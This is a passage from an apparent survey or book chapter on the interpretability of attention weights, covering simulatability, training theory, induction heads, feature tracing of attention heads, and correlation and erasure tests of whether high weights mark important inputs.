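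The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most in predicting them, by 18 to 24 points. But when Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama itself. Much of the information in the explanation was about the passage and would have helped predict any competent model.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. The study asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets in which half of those outputs were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With only a task description and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier.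 Presumably many of the texts mislead different models in the same way. Adding explanations, including word scores from LIME, changed the predictions little. Hiding the class names didn't fix the test, because the "explanations" that then scored highest merely revealed the hidden names.

ALMANACS avoids the simplest form of this shortcut because its questions have no correct answers, but GPT-4 may still have relied on general knowledge of how language models respond. Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains from explanations where the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and they do not claim that predictors ignore explanations altogether.

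Attention did better in a test on machine translation in which another neural network used the explanations. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, took importance maps from trained transformers and fed them into the attention layers of a smaller student network. Maps made from attention weights were among the three kinds that improved the student's translations most, ahead of saliency and integrated gradients. However, the maps depended on the finished target sentence, so they gave the student information about the answer. Attention maps were also the easiest for a separate transformer to reproduce, and the easier a map was to reproduce, the more it helped. Attention maps may have helped partly because their format suits another attention layer, which is little evidence that they suit a person.

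### Readable weights on unreadable states

Decomposability is a weaker requirement than simulatability. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, but nobody has to hold them all in mind at once. The case for attention as transparent is strongest under this criterion, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) make it in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace. Jain and Wallace had asked how far each input word is responsible for the output, which Wiegreffe and Pinter regard as a demand to understand the whole model. They argue that a single component can be transparent without meeting that demand, and that attention qualifies because it gives an "easily-understandable weighting of hidden states". They consider it sensible to treat attention as a source of partial transparency.

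In a one-layer classifier, the attention component itself is interpretable because each attention weight has an exact meaning as a share of an average. Hardly any other number in the network can be explained in one sentence.

Lipton's definition requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable, which rules out models that use heavily engineered or anonymous features. Words meet this requirement, but attention weights apply to hidden states. In the 179-word example, 179 readable weights multiply 45,824 unlabeled components. Each hidden state mixes information from several words, so the word under a dark patch of a heatmap only roughly describes what the network averaged.

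In GPT-2 small, the token labels on an attention heatmap are accurate only for the 12 heads in the first layer, where each input vector represents a single token and its position. The other 132 heads weight vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens.

Even a readable number can change in meaning when the model's other inputs change. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Attention weights have a similar weakness because they must sum to one. If "slow" is removed from "boring slow film" and the scores of the other words stay the same, the weight on "boring" rises from 0.67 to 0.88.

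Finally, a model may be too complex to understand as a whole even if each of its parts is understandable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that each rule in a model may be simple, but with enough rules no one can work out the model's decision by thought alone. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a decomposable model becomes simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. In *Trust me if you can*, Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 methods that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. They rated 20 as decomposable but only two as simulatable, and only the same two as algorithmically transparent.

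The 72 million attention weights of GPT-2 small illustrate the same gap. Each has a clear meaning within one average in one head. To explain the output, a person would also need to know what the values contain, how the next matrices transform them and how 12 layers of such steps combine. This objection doesn't refute Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim, which is only about a part of the model.

### What is known about training

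Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning algorithm, including whether training will converge and whether it leads to a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses the same term for understanding how a trained model produces its output. Attention does better by this second definition because its formulas can be analyzed mathematically.

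For linear models, he notes, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. The surface is convex: it curves upwards like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill will approach the bottom from any starting point. The loss surface of an attention model is not convex and can have many valleys. The one that training reaches depends on the random starting values and the size and order of the steps.

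Several solutions may also be equally good. In the three-word review, the weighted average was −2.24. A network that gave "boring" all the weight and a value of −2.24 would produce the same average, as would one that weighted the words equally and gave each a value of −2.24. A loss that depends only on the prediction would be the same for all three networks, though their heatmaps would differ greatly. Retraining with a new random seed can change the attention weights, to a degree that varies by dataset.

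Theorists have nevertheless proved something about what training favours in small attention models. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, study a classifier with one attention layer:

$$f(X) = v^\top X^\top \mathrm{softmax}(Kp)$$

The rows of $X$ are the tokens of a text, the rows of $K$ are their keys, $p$ is the query and $v$ holds the output parameters. In the main results, $v$ stays fixed and training adjusts only $p$. The rating of each token $x_t$ is $Y\, v^\top x_t$, where $Y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. It measures how strongly the token alone would push the output towards the correct answer.

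They prove that under certain conditions the query grows without limit while its direction settles down. The final direction solves a problem familiar from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier:

$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_i^{*} - k_{it}) \ge 1$$

The constraint holds for every training text $i$ and every token $t$ other than the selected one, whose key is $k_i^{*}$. The query ends up pointing in the direction that separates the selected token's key from all the other keys by the widest margin. As the query grows, softmax moves all the weight to the selected token. If the query vector for "boring slow film" became three times as long, the scores would go from 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0, and the weight on "boring" would rise from 0.67 to 0.95. A sharper heatmap may therefore mean only that the model was trained for longer.

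This is the closest thing to a theoretical argument that large weights mark useful tokens, because the rating determines which tokens training can select. But Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the top-rated token only for a single training text in which all the other tokens have equal ratings. In general they prove convergence to a locally optimal token, one rated higher than its closest competitors, and only if training starts near enough to that solution. A better token elsewhere in the text may therefore get no weight.

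They also trained a vision transformer on small images for 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the attention maps became sparser as the attention parameters grew. This agrees with the theory, but the proofs don't cover such a network because they assume a single query and separable tokens and exclude self-attention. For training $v$ and $p$ together, the 2023 paper analyses only idealised solutions under a size limit and lists the behaviour of gradient descent as an open problem. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) extends the analysis to mirror descent, a family of training methods that includes gradient descent, and again deals mainly with locally optimal tokens.

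In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) analyse a model that consists only of a value matrix multiplied by a softmax. Training both parts together drives the weights towards a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, even though many spread-out sets of weights would fit the target equally well. This happens because a position with a slight lead gets larger updates to its value, which raises its weight further. For the logistic loss, they prove that the order of the positions never changes, so the weight concentrates on whichever position had the best value at the random start.

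In that model, a weight of nearly 1 reflects an accident of initialisation. A real network computes its scores from the text, and the model of Varre and colleagues does not, so the result doesn't show that peaked heatmaps are arbitrary in general. It does make a peaked heatmap weaker evidence that the task depends on one word. It also complicates the argument that joint training makes the weights trustworthy, because Varre and colleagues attribute the effect to the joint training of scores and values, not to softmax alone.

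Concentrated attention weights can also identify the correct position. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a task in which a model has to find a matching earlier item and copy from it. The paper proves that, under explicit assumptions, gradient descent on a minimal attention model moves all the weight to the true match, so a heatmap would show the one correct position.

None of these proofs covers several attention layers trained at the same time. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) prove global convergence for any number of layers trained together, which they believe is the first such proof. They say earlier work replaced softmax with a linear approximation, assumed unlimited data, or trained one layer at a time. They show that the avoidable prediction error shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps, down to a remainder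 that shrinks as the training set grows.

The setting is still far from GPT-2. Each layer has one head and no feed-forward network, the data come from a fixed linear rule with Gaussian noise, and training uses a special algorithm instead of ordinary gradient descent. The guarantee also covers the prediction error, not the attention weights. In the idealised version with unlimited data, Goel and colleagues show that changing one scale factor alters the attention scores but not the loss, and their algorithm holds that factor fixed. So a proof that training finds the best predictions may not establish which attention weights it finds.

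### Human reasoning and local explanations

One objection is that these standards are too high. Lipton himself remarks that humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency. A doctor can't list the neural events behind a diagnosis, and patients accept spoken reasons instead. If a person's decisions can be explained without transparency, perhaps an attention model's outputs can be too.

The comparison with human reasons shows that a useful explanation doesn't require a transparent system, but it gives weaker support for using attention weights as explanations. Lipton counts the reasons people give as post-hoc explanations, and notes that they can mislead because the process behind a decision may be distinct from the process behind its explanation. His example is admissions decisions that officials attribute to "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis is race or gender. Defending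 attention weights by this comparison therefore gives up the advantage that intrinsic explanations were supposed to have. Lipton asks that post-hoc explanations come with a clear objective and evidence that they achieve it, and attention weights would have to meet the same demand.

A local explanation doesn't need a simulatable model either. Anyone can use occlusion to check whether a model would still have called a review negative without the word "boring", and the check works equally well for a three-word calculation and for 85 billion multiplications. With a simulatable model, a reader can also follow the steps to see where the word comes in, but this isn't feasible with a transformer.

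## Local explanations and global claims

Someone who can't follow a whole model may still want to know why it gave one particular output. Bibal and colleagues place most uses of attention here, among local explanations, and the way a network computes its weights supports them. In a transformer, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on their hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$ and on two learned matrices:

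$$e_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

After training, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stay the same for every input. In one head of GPT-2 small, they contain 98,304 numbers in total. The hidden states change with the text, so the attention scores and weights change too, and a heatmap of the weights therefore describes a single forward pass.

Attention weights are local in that they are computed for one input. A local explanation also has to account for the model's output on that input, which is harder to do with attention weights alone.

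### Missing class and missing sign

In a standard one-layer classifier, the scores for all classes come from the same weighted average. Position $t$ adds the following amount to the score of class $c$:

$$\alpha_t\,(w_c \cdot h_t)$$

Here $w_c$ holds the output layer's parameters for that class. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is the same for all classes. Suppose a classifier sorts forum posts into motorcycles, medicine and guns, and gives "helmet" a weight of 0.6. If $w_c \cdot h_t$ is 3 for motorcycles, 1 for medicine and −1 for guns, the word adds 1.8 to the motorcycles score and 0.6 to the medicine score, and subtracts 0.6 from the guns score. A user who asks "why motorcycles?" and a user who asks "why not guns?" get the same heatmap. Gradient × input would give them different answers, because it starts from the score of a chosen class. The problem is larger in a language model such as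 GPT-2 small, which uses the same set of attention weights to score all 50,257 possible next tokens.

Designers can avoid this by giving each output its own weights, as Pawar and colleagues' legal system does with separate heads for each statute. But the weights still have no sign, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against an output.

In a classifier with a recurrent network under its attention layer, the hidden state for "funny" also reflects the word before it. In the table, a positive score favours a good review.

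| Review | Word | Attention weight | Score of hidden state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very funny film" | very | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| | funny | 0.6 | +2.0 | +1.20 |
| | film | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "hardly funny film" | hardly | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| | funny | 0.6 | −2.0 | −1.20 |
| | film | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The totals are +1.35 and −1.50, so the classifier gets both reviews right. "Funny" has a weight of 0.6 in both but pushes the verdict in opposite directions. Its average weight is also 0.6, which makes the word look consistently important and hides the reversal. Its average contribution is zero, which is worse because it makes the word look irrelevant. A global claim about "funny" would have to distinguish the contexts in which the word appears.

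*Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) traces attention back to the input words and averages each word's score over a test set. Words that express strong emotion score highly and common filler words do not, so the averages pick out relevant vocabulary. But according to the paper, very positive and very negative words should both score highly, because the scores do not distinguish positive from negative emotion.

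### Attention scores and polarity scores

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, looked for a measure of a word's importance that would hold across a corpus. They gave each word two numbers:

$$a = \frac{e \cdot V}{\lambda}, \qquad s = e \cdot W$$

In these formulas, $e$ is the word's vector, $V$ is a learned query that is the same for every text, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $W$ holds the output parameters. The attention score $a$ is the number that softmax turns into a weight. The polarity score $s$ measures how strongly the word shifts the prediction, and in which direction. A text's score is the sum of its words' polarity scores, each multiplied by the word's attention weight.

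Their main model applies attention directly to word vectors, with no recurrent network underneath. The scores are therefore global. Each word has the same two scores in every text, so "funny" could not change sign as it did above.

Sun and Lu analysed how training changes the two scores. They assumed balanced data in which every word is clearly positive, clearly negative or neutral. With a suitable $\lambda$, training should give words tied to one class polarity scores far from zero and higher attention scores than neutral words. Experiments on film reviews and newsgroup posts showed this pattern at $\lambda = 10$.

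At $\lambda = 100$, the pattern broke down, and the attention scores were no longer a sensible guide to the vocabulary. On short film-review sentences, positive words had lower attention scores than neutral ones, yet accuracy fell only from 82.2 to 81.2 per cent. Such a large $\lambda$ makes all the weights nearly equal, so the model classifies a text by a plain average of its words' polarity scores.

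Sun and Lu also found the three-word text "is this progress", in which the neutral word "progress" got the largest weight. All three words had negative attention scores, but the score of "progress" was the highest. With scores of −1.5, −1.2 and −0.2, for example, its weight would be 0.61. They conclude that weights measure a word's importance only relative to its neighbours, while attention scores capture its "absolute importance". The claim about scores is a bit too strong. Since only differences between scores matter, a score is also relative, but to the whole vocabulary instead of one sentence.

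### What averages reveal about heads

Most global claims about attention concern the roles of particular transformer heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) collected the weights of BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads gave more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token, and five did so to the next one.

They then tested whether any heads match grammatical relations. For each word in a set of annotated newspaper sentences, they took the other word with the largest weight as the predicted grammatical partner. As a baseline, they always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance worked best.

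| Relation | Best head, % correct | Best fixed distance, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the film") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("film review") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The results for determiners and direct objects are striking because nobody had trained BERT on grammatical annotations. But each row shows the best of 144 heads, and no single head does well on grammar as a whole. The information is spread across the heads, and a small classifier that combined all their weights with word vectors found the right partner 77 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when BERT's layers had random parameters.

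None of this shows that BERT relies on these heads for a given prediction. Clark and colleagues were studying what the model had learned "rather than explaining model predictions", and they consider a head that tracks a grammatical relation an important finding even if a later task doesn't always use it.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did a similar analysis of GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They left out attention to the first token, which took 57 per cent of the total and seemed to serve as a default target. One head directed 43 per cent of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21 per cent. To separate heads that respond to content from heads that respond only to position, they defined a measure of variability:

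$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}(x)$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in sentence $x$, and $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is its average over all sentences. A head that produces the same pattern for every sentence scores 0.

One head, which attends to the previous token, scored 0.004. GPT-2 recomputes this head's weights for every input, but they are almost the same whatever the text is about, so a heatmap of them explains very little about any one output. The same head also matched grammar more closely than any other, with 42 per cent of its attention linking grammatically related words. But 42 per cent of neighbouring tokens in the corpus are related, so the head would get this figure without responding to grammar. Clark and colleagues' fixed-distance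 baseline guards against mistaking such a match for evidence that a head responds to grammar.

Bibal and colleagues accept both studies as evidence that attention can be a global explanation for tasks involving syntax. That seems right if the goal is to explain where the heads attend. Explaining the model's outputs also requires describing what the heads do with the information they collect.

### Induction heads and the fixed matrices

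Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give such an account for induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the pattern continues with "Sally". The paper describes a circuit of two heads in different layers.

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The hidden state at "Sally" now records that "Aunt" came before.
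2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches this record, so "Sally" gets a large weight.
3. The head's output raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. By their definition, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make the model more likely to predict the attended token. A heatmap can show where the head attends, but not how its output affects the prediction.

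A rule derived from fixed matrices applies across inputs, which no collection of heatmaps can guarantee. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a relatively simple structure in the matrices that implement an induction head. In their simplified transformer, three dimensions of the parameter space account for the head's emergence during training. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) aims to express the computations of attention heads as readable rules, such as one that makes an output more likely when two features occur at different positions.

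Olsson and colleagues also made the bolder claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They studied 34 transformers and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models that consist only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, and they call this evidence strong and causal. For large models, they rate the evidence for their claim as medium and correlational.

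In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova later disabled induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Disabling even a few of them cut performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32 per cent, bringing it close to random guessing. This is good causal evidence that these heads matter in larger models, though it doesn't show whether they account for most in-context learning.

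### Tracing why a head attends

Even a correct account of where a head attends leaves open why it attends there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic. They first trained a separate network to break each hidden state into features, which are directions that researchers can often label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If the hidden state at the query position is roughly $\sum_a f_a v_a$ and the one at the key position is roughly $\sum_b g_b v_b$, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

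$$e \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, \big(v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b\big)$$

The full formula also has bias and error terms. $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, so the part in brackets is fixed and describes how well two features match in general. The strengths $f_a$ and $g_b$ depend on the input, so the formula separates the global part of an attention score from the local part.

Kamath and colleagues applied their new method to a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". With their earlier method, they could see only that the model had attended to "Sally", which they call "not a useful explanation". The new method showed that the relevant heads combine two heuristics, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side, in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of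 the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

In another case, they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because changing the supposed cause changed both the attention and the output.

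The method explains attention scores before softmax, but each attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues could inspect those scores but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. They also named each head after its role in one prompt, though they did not expect that to be its only role.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) confirmed that suspicion by examining heads of the same model on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text, also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Their best guess is that it attends more generally to whatever content the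 model is about to repeat.

A third head attends to places that don't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. This behaviour was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the token "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the hidden state at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. No one could have worked out this role from the tokens under the heatmap, and Luger and colleagues think they have identified only part of what the head does.

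### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested a global claim about average attention. The claim was that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information across a clause. If they do so through the attention they receive, giving them more attention should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before softmax, in every head and layer of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and OPT-1.3B.

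At the largest setting, a constant of 2, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-1B. The effects on the models' performance were small or inconsistent:

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at long ones, about zero overall |
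| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5 points worse, from only two runs |

In GPT-2, inserting new commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states rather than through the amount of attention they get. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because they placed the random words at random positions, not at clause boundaries.

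They list several other limits. They verified the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the most important null results are at 40 to 90 tokens, where the added constant may have had less effect. The rise was also modest, given that adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to the unchanged tokens. The two LLaMA models had only two runs each. All the models were base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the texts were English Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens. The paper formally defines "degradation", the quantity behind the reported points, only for attention itself, which makes the size of the effects hard to interpret.

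Even if we accept the experiment's result, it concerns attention averaged over all heads. Raising every head's attention to function words by the same rule could easily help some heads and disrupt others. In the banana example, Kamath and colleagues changed specific features in a few selected heads, and the answer flipped. The two results are compatible if attention affects behaviour through particular heads that carry particular information. In that case, an average over all heads is a poor guide to what a model does.

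## Tests of whether high weights mark important inputs

If a heatmap of attention weights explains a prediction, the darkest words should be the ones that affected the output most. Researchers test this in two basic ways. They can compute an importance measure, such as a gradient, for every word and check whether it ranks the words in the same order as the attention weights. Or they can remove the words with the largest weights and see how much the output changes.

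### Correlation with gradients and occlusion

Jain and Wallace ran the first kind of test in 2019, on twelve tasks. Seven involved classifying texts: two sets of film reviews, tweets that may report a drug's side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, business or world news, and hospital discharge summaries, in one task for diabetes and in another for two types of anaemia. Four were question-answering tasks, one based on CNN news articles and three on bAbI, a set of artificial stories in which the answer depends on one, two or three sentences. The last task, SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

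They compared two main kinds of encoder, the part of the network that produces the hidden states. In the BiLSTM, each hidden state carries information from the whole text. The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so the hidden state for "boring" depends only on that word, and the attention layer's weighted average is the first step that combines information from different words.

"Attention is not Explanation" computes two measures of importance for each word in a test input. The first is the absolute gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second is occlusion, which the paper calls leave-one-out, and it measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the word is removed. Neither measure shows whether a word pushed the prediction up or down.

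They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of words. If attention and the importance measure put the two words of a pair in the same order, the pair is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ words, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In "boring slow film", attention and occlusion both rank "boring" first, "slow" second and "film" third if the signs of the occlusion scores are ignored. τ is therefore 1, but it doesn't reflect that "slow" made the verdict milder.

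The table gives the mean τ for eight of the tasks. A range means that the figure differed between classes.

| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | Averaging encoder, gradient | BiLSTM, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
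| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting sentences | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. At 0.65, the share is about 82 per cent. The correlation on IMDB was statistically significant for at least 99 per cent of reviews, but mainly because the reviews are long, and even a weak correlation is significant if there are enough words.

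Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was the problem, since it computes attention over hidden states that may reflect every word, while a heatmap assigns each weight to one word. The formula for their gradient supports this. With the weights fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{s} \alpha_s \left(\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

In a BiLSTM, word $t$ affects all the hidden states $h_s$, so its gradient is a sum of terms that depends on the weights at every position. In the averaging encoder, the word affects only its own hidden state, so the gradient has a single term, which contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. Some of the high correlation for the averaging encoder therefore results from the measure itself. Models with this encoder also performed markedly worse than the BiLSTM models on the question-answering tasks.

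### How much a weak correlation proves

One objection to the test is that τ counts every pair of words equally. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, and only 178 of them include the top word. If attention and the gradient agreed on the top word and ordered the rest at random, τ would average about 0.01. Attention might still be a good explanation for a user who looks only at the darkest words.

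Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words may add noise and that agreement may be strong for the top few words. They reply that noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and occlusion, but those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. They also cite the stronger correlations for the averaging encoder. This second reply is less convincing because the attention weight is a factor in that encoder's importance measure, so any noise in the weights affects both sides of the comparison.

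A more basic objection is that a low correlation shows only that two measures differ, not which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and occlusion are not ground truth, and that how much correlation a reliable explanation needs is subjective. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) developed this objection in *Order in the Court*, comparing several explanation methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Neely's team concluded that agreement between methods should not be used to judge their quality without a proper ground truth. In a follow-up a year later, the team found little correlation among the methods, particularly in complex settings.

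This makes a low τ weaker evidence that a heatmap is unfaithful, but it does not support using attention as an explanation. If the methods disagree about the ranking, they cannot all be right, and their disagreement is no evidence that attention is.

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that attention weights are not Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. Shapley values might seem a natural standard for importance because they are the only way of dividing a payoff that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the payoff for a set of words could be the total attention they receive when no other words are present. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so any set with at least one word has a payoff of 1. A word increases the payoff only if it is added first, which happens in a third of the possible orders when there are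 three words. "Boring", "slow" and "film" therefore each have a Shapley value of 1/3, while their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The proof removes one possible reason to read attention weights as fair shares of the credit. The weights could still be a good guide to importance, because a measure can rank words well without being a Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also proved that attention flow, a measure computed by treating the weights as capacities in a network of pipes, does give Shapley values within a layer.

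### Erasing the most attended items

Removal tests measure the output directly, so they depend less on agreement between methods. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith used a test that was easier for attention weights to pass than Jain and Wallace's. They tested whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those states relate to words.

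Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for film, product and business reviews. Some were hierarchical attention networks, which combine words into sentences and then sentences into a document. Others had a single attention layer over all the words. For both designs, they tried a recurrent encoder, a convolutional one that mixes only neighbouring words, and no encoder. They tested only the final attention layer.

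To erase an item, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights so that they again summed to one, and reran the classification layer. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero in a way that the model never met in training. If $c$ is the original average, erasing item $i$ changes it by

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(c - h_i)$$

The effect of erasing an item grows with its attention weight, but it also depends on how far the item's hidden state is from the average. If the hidden state equals the average, erasing the item changes nothing, even if its weight is 0.9.

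In their first experiment, Serrano and Smith erased either the item with the largest weight or another item chosen at random. Erasing the top item usually had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the two effects were often almost the same, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. The next table shows how often an erasure changed the predicted class in the hierarchical recurrent models, where the items are sentences.

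| Dataset | Only the top sentence, % | Only the random sentence, % | Either one, % | Neither, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Attention clearly does better than chance at identifying important sentences. When only one of the two erasures changed the class, it was the erasure of the top-weighted sentence roughly three to nine times as often as the other. But in more than 84 per cent of cases neither erasure changed the class, even though these documents average only about 4 to 16 sentences.

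Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. A change of class is also a coarse measure, because a deletion can have a large effect without changing the class. Deleting "boring" from the three-word review moves the average from −2.24 to −0.73, but the prediction stays negative.

Their second experiment erases items one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the class changes, which allows for redundancy among the items. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. Attention often needed fewer erasures than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient needed fewer erasures than attention for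 more than half of the texts. In every such model, the gradient needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because its sign shows whether an input supports or opposes the predicted class. A sentence with a high attention weight may count against that class, in which case erasing it strengthens the prediction. Ranking by gradient puts such a sentence near the bottom, while ranking by attention may put it at the top. The comparison is still fair, since people who use heatmaps usually want to know what supported the decision.

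The number of words that had to be removed to change the decision also depended on the encoder. In single-layer models with a recurrent encoder, the decision often held until a very large share of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention generally did at least as well as the gradient. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent networks spread the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states, in which case no short list of positions can account for the decision.

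### What the formulas have in common

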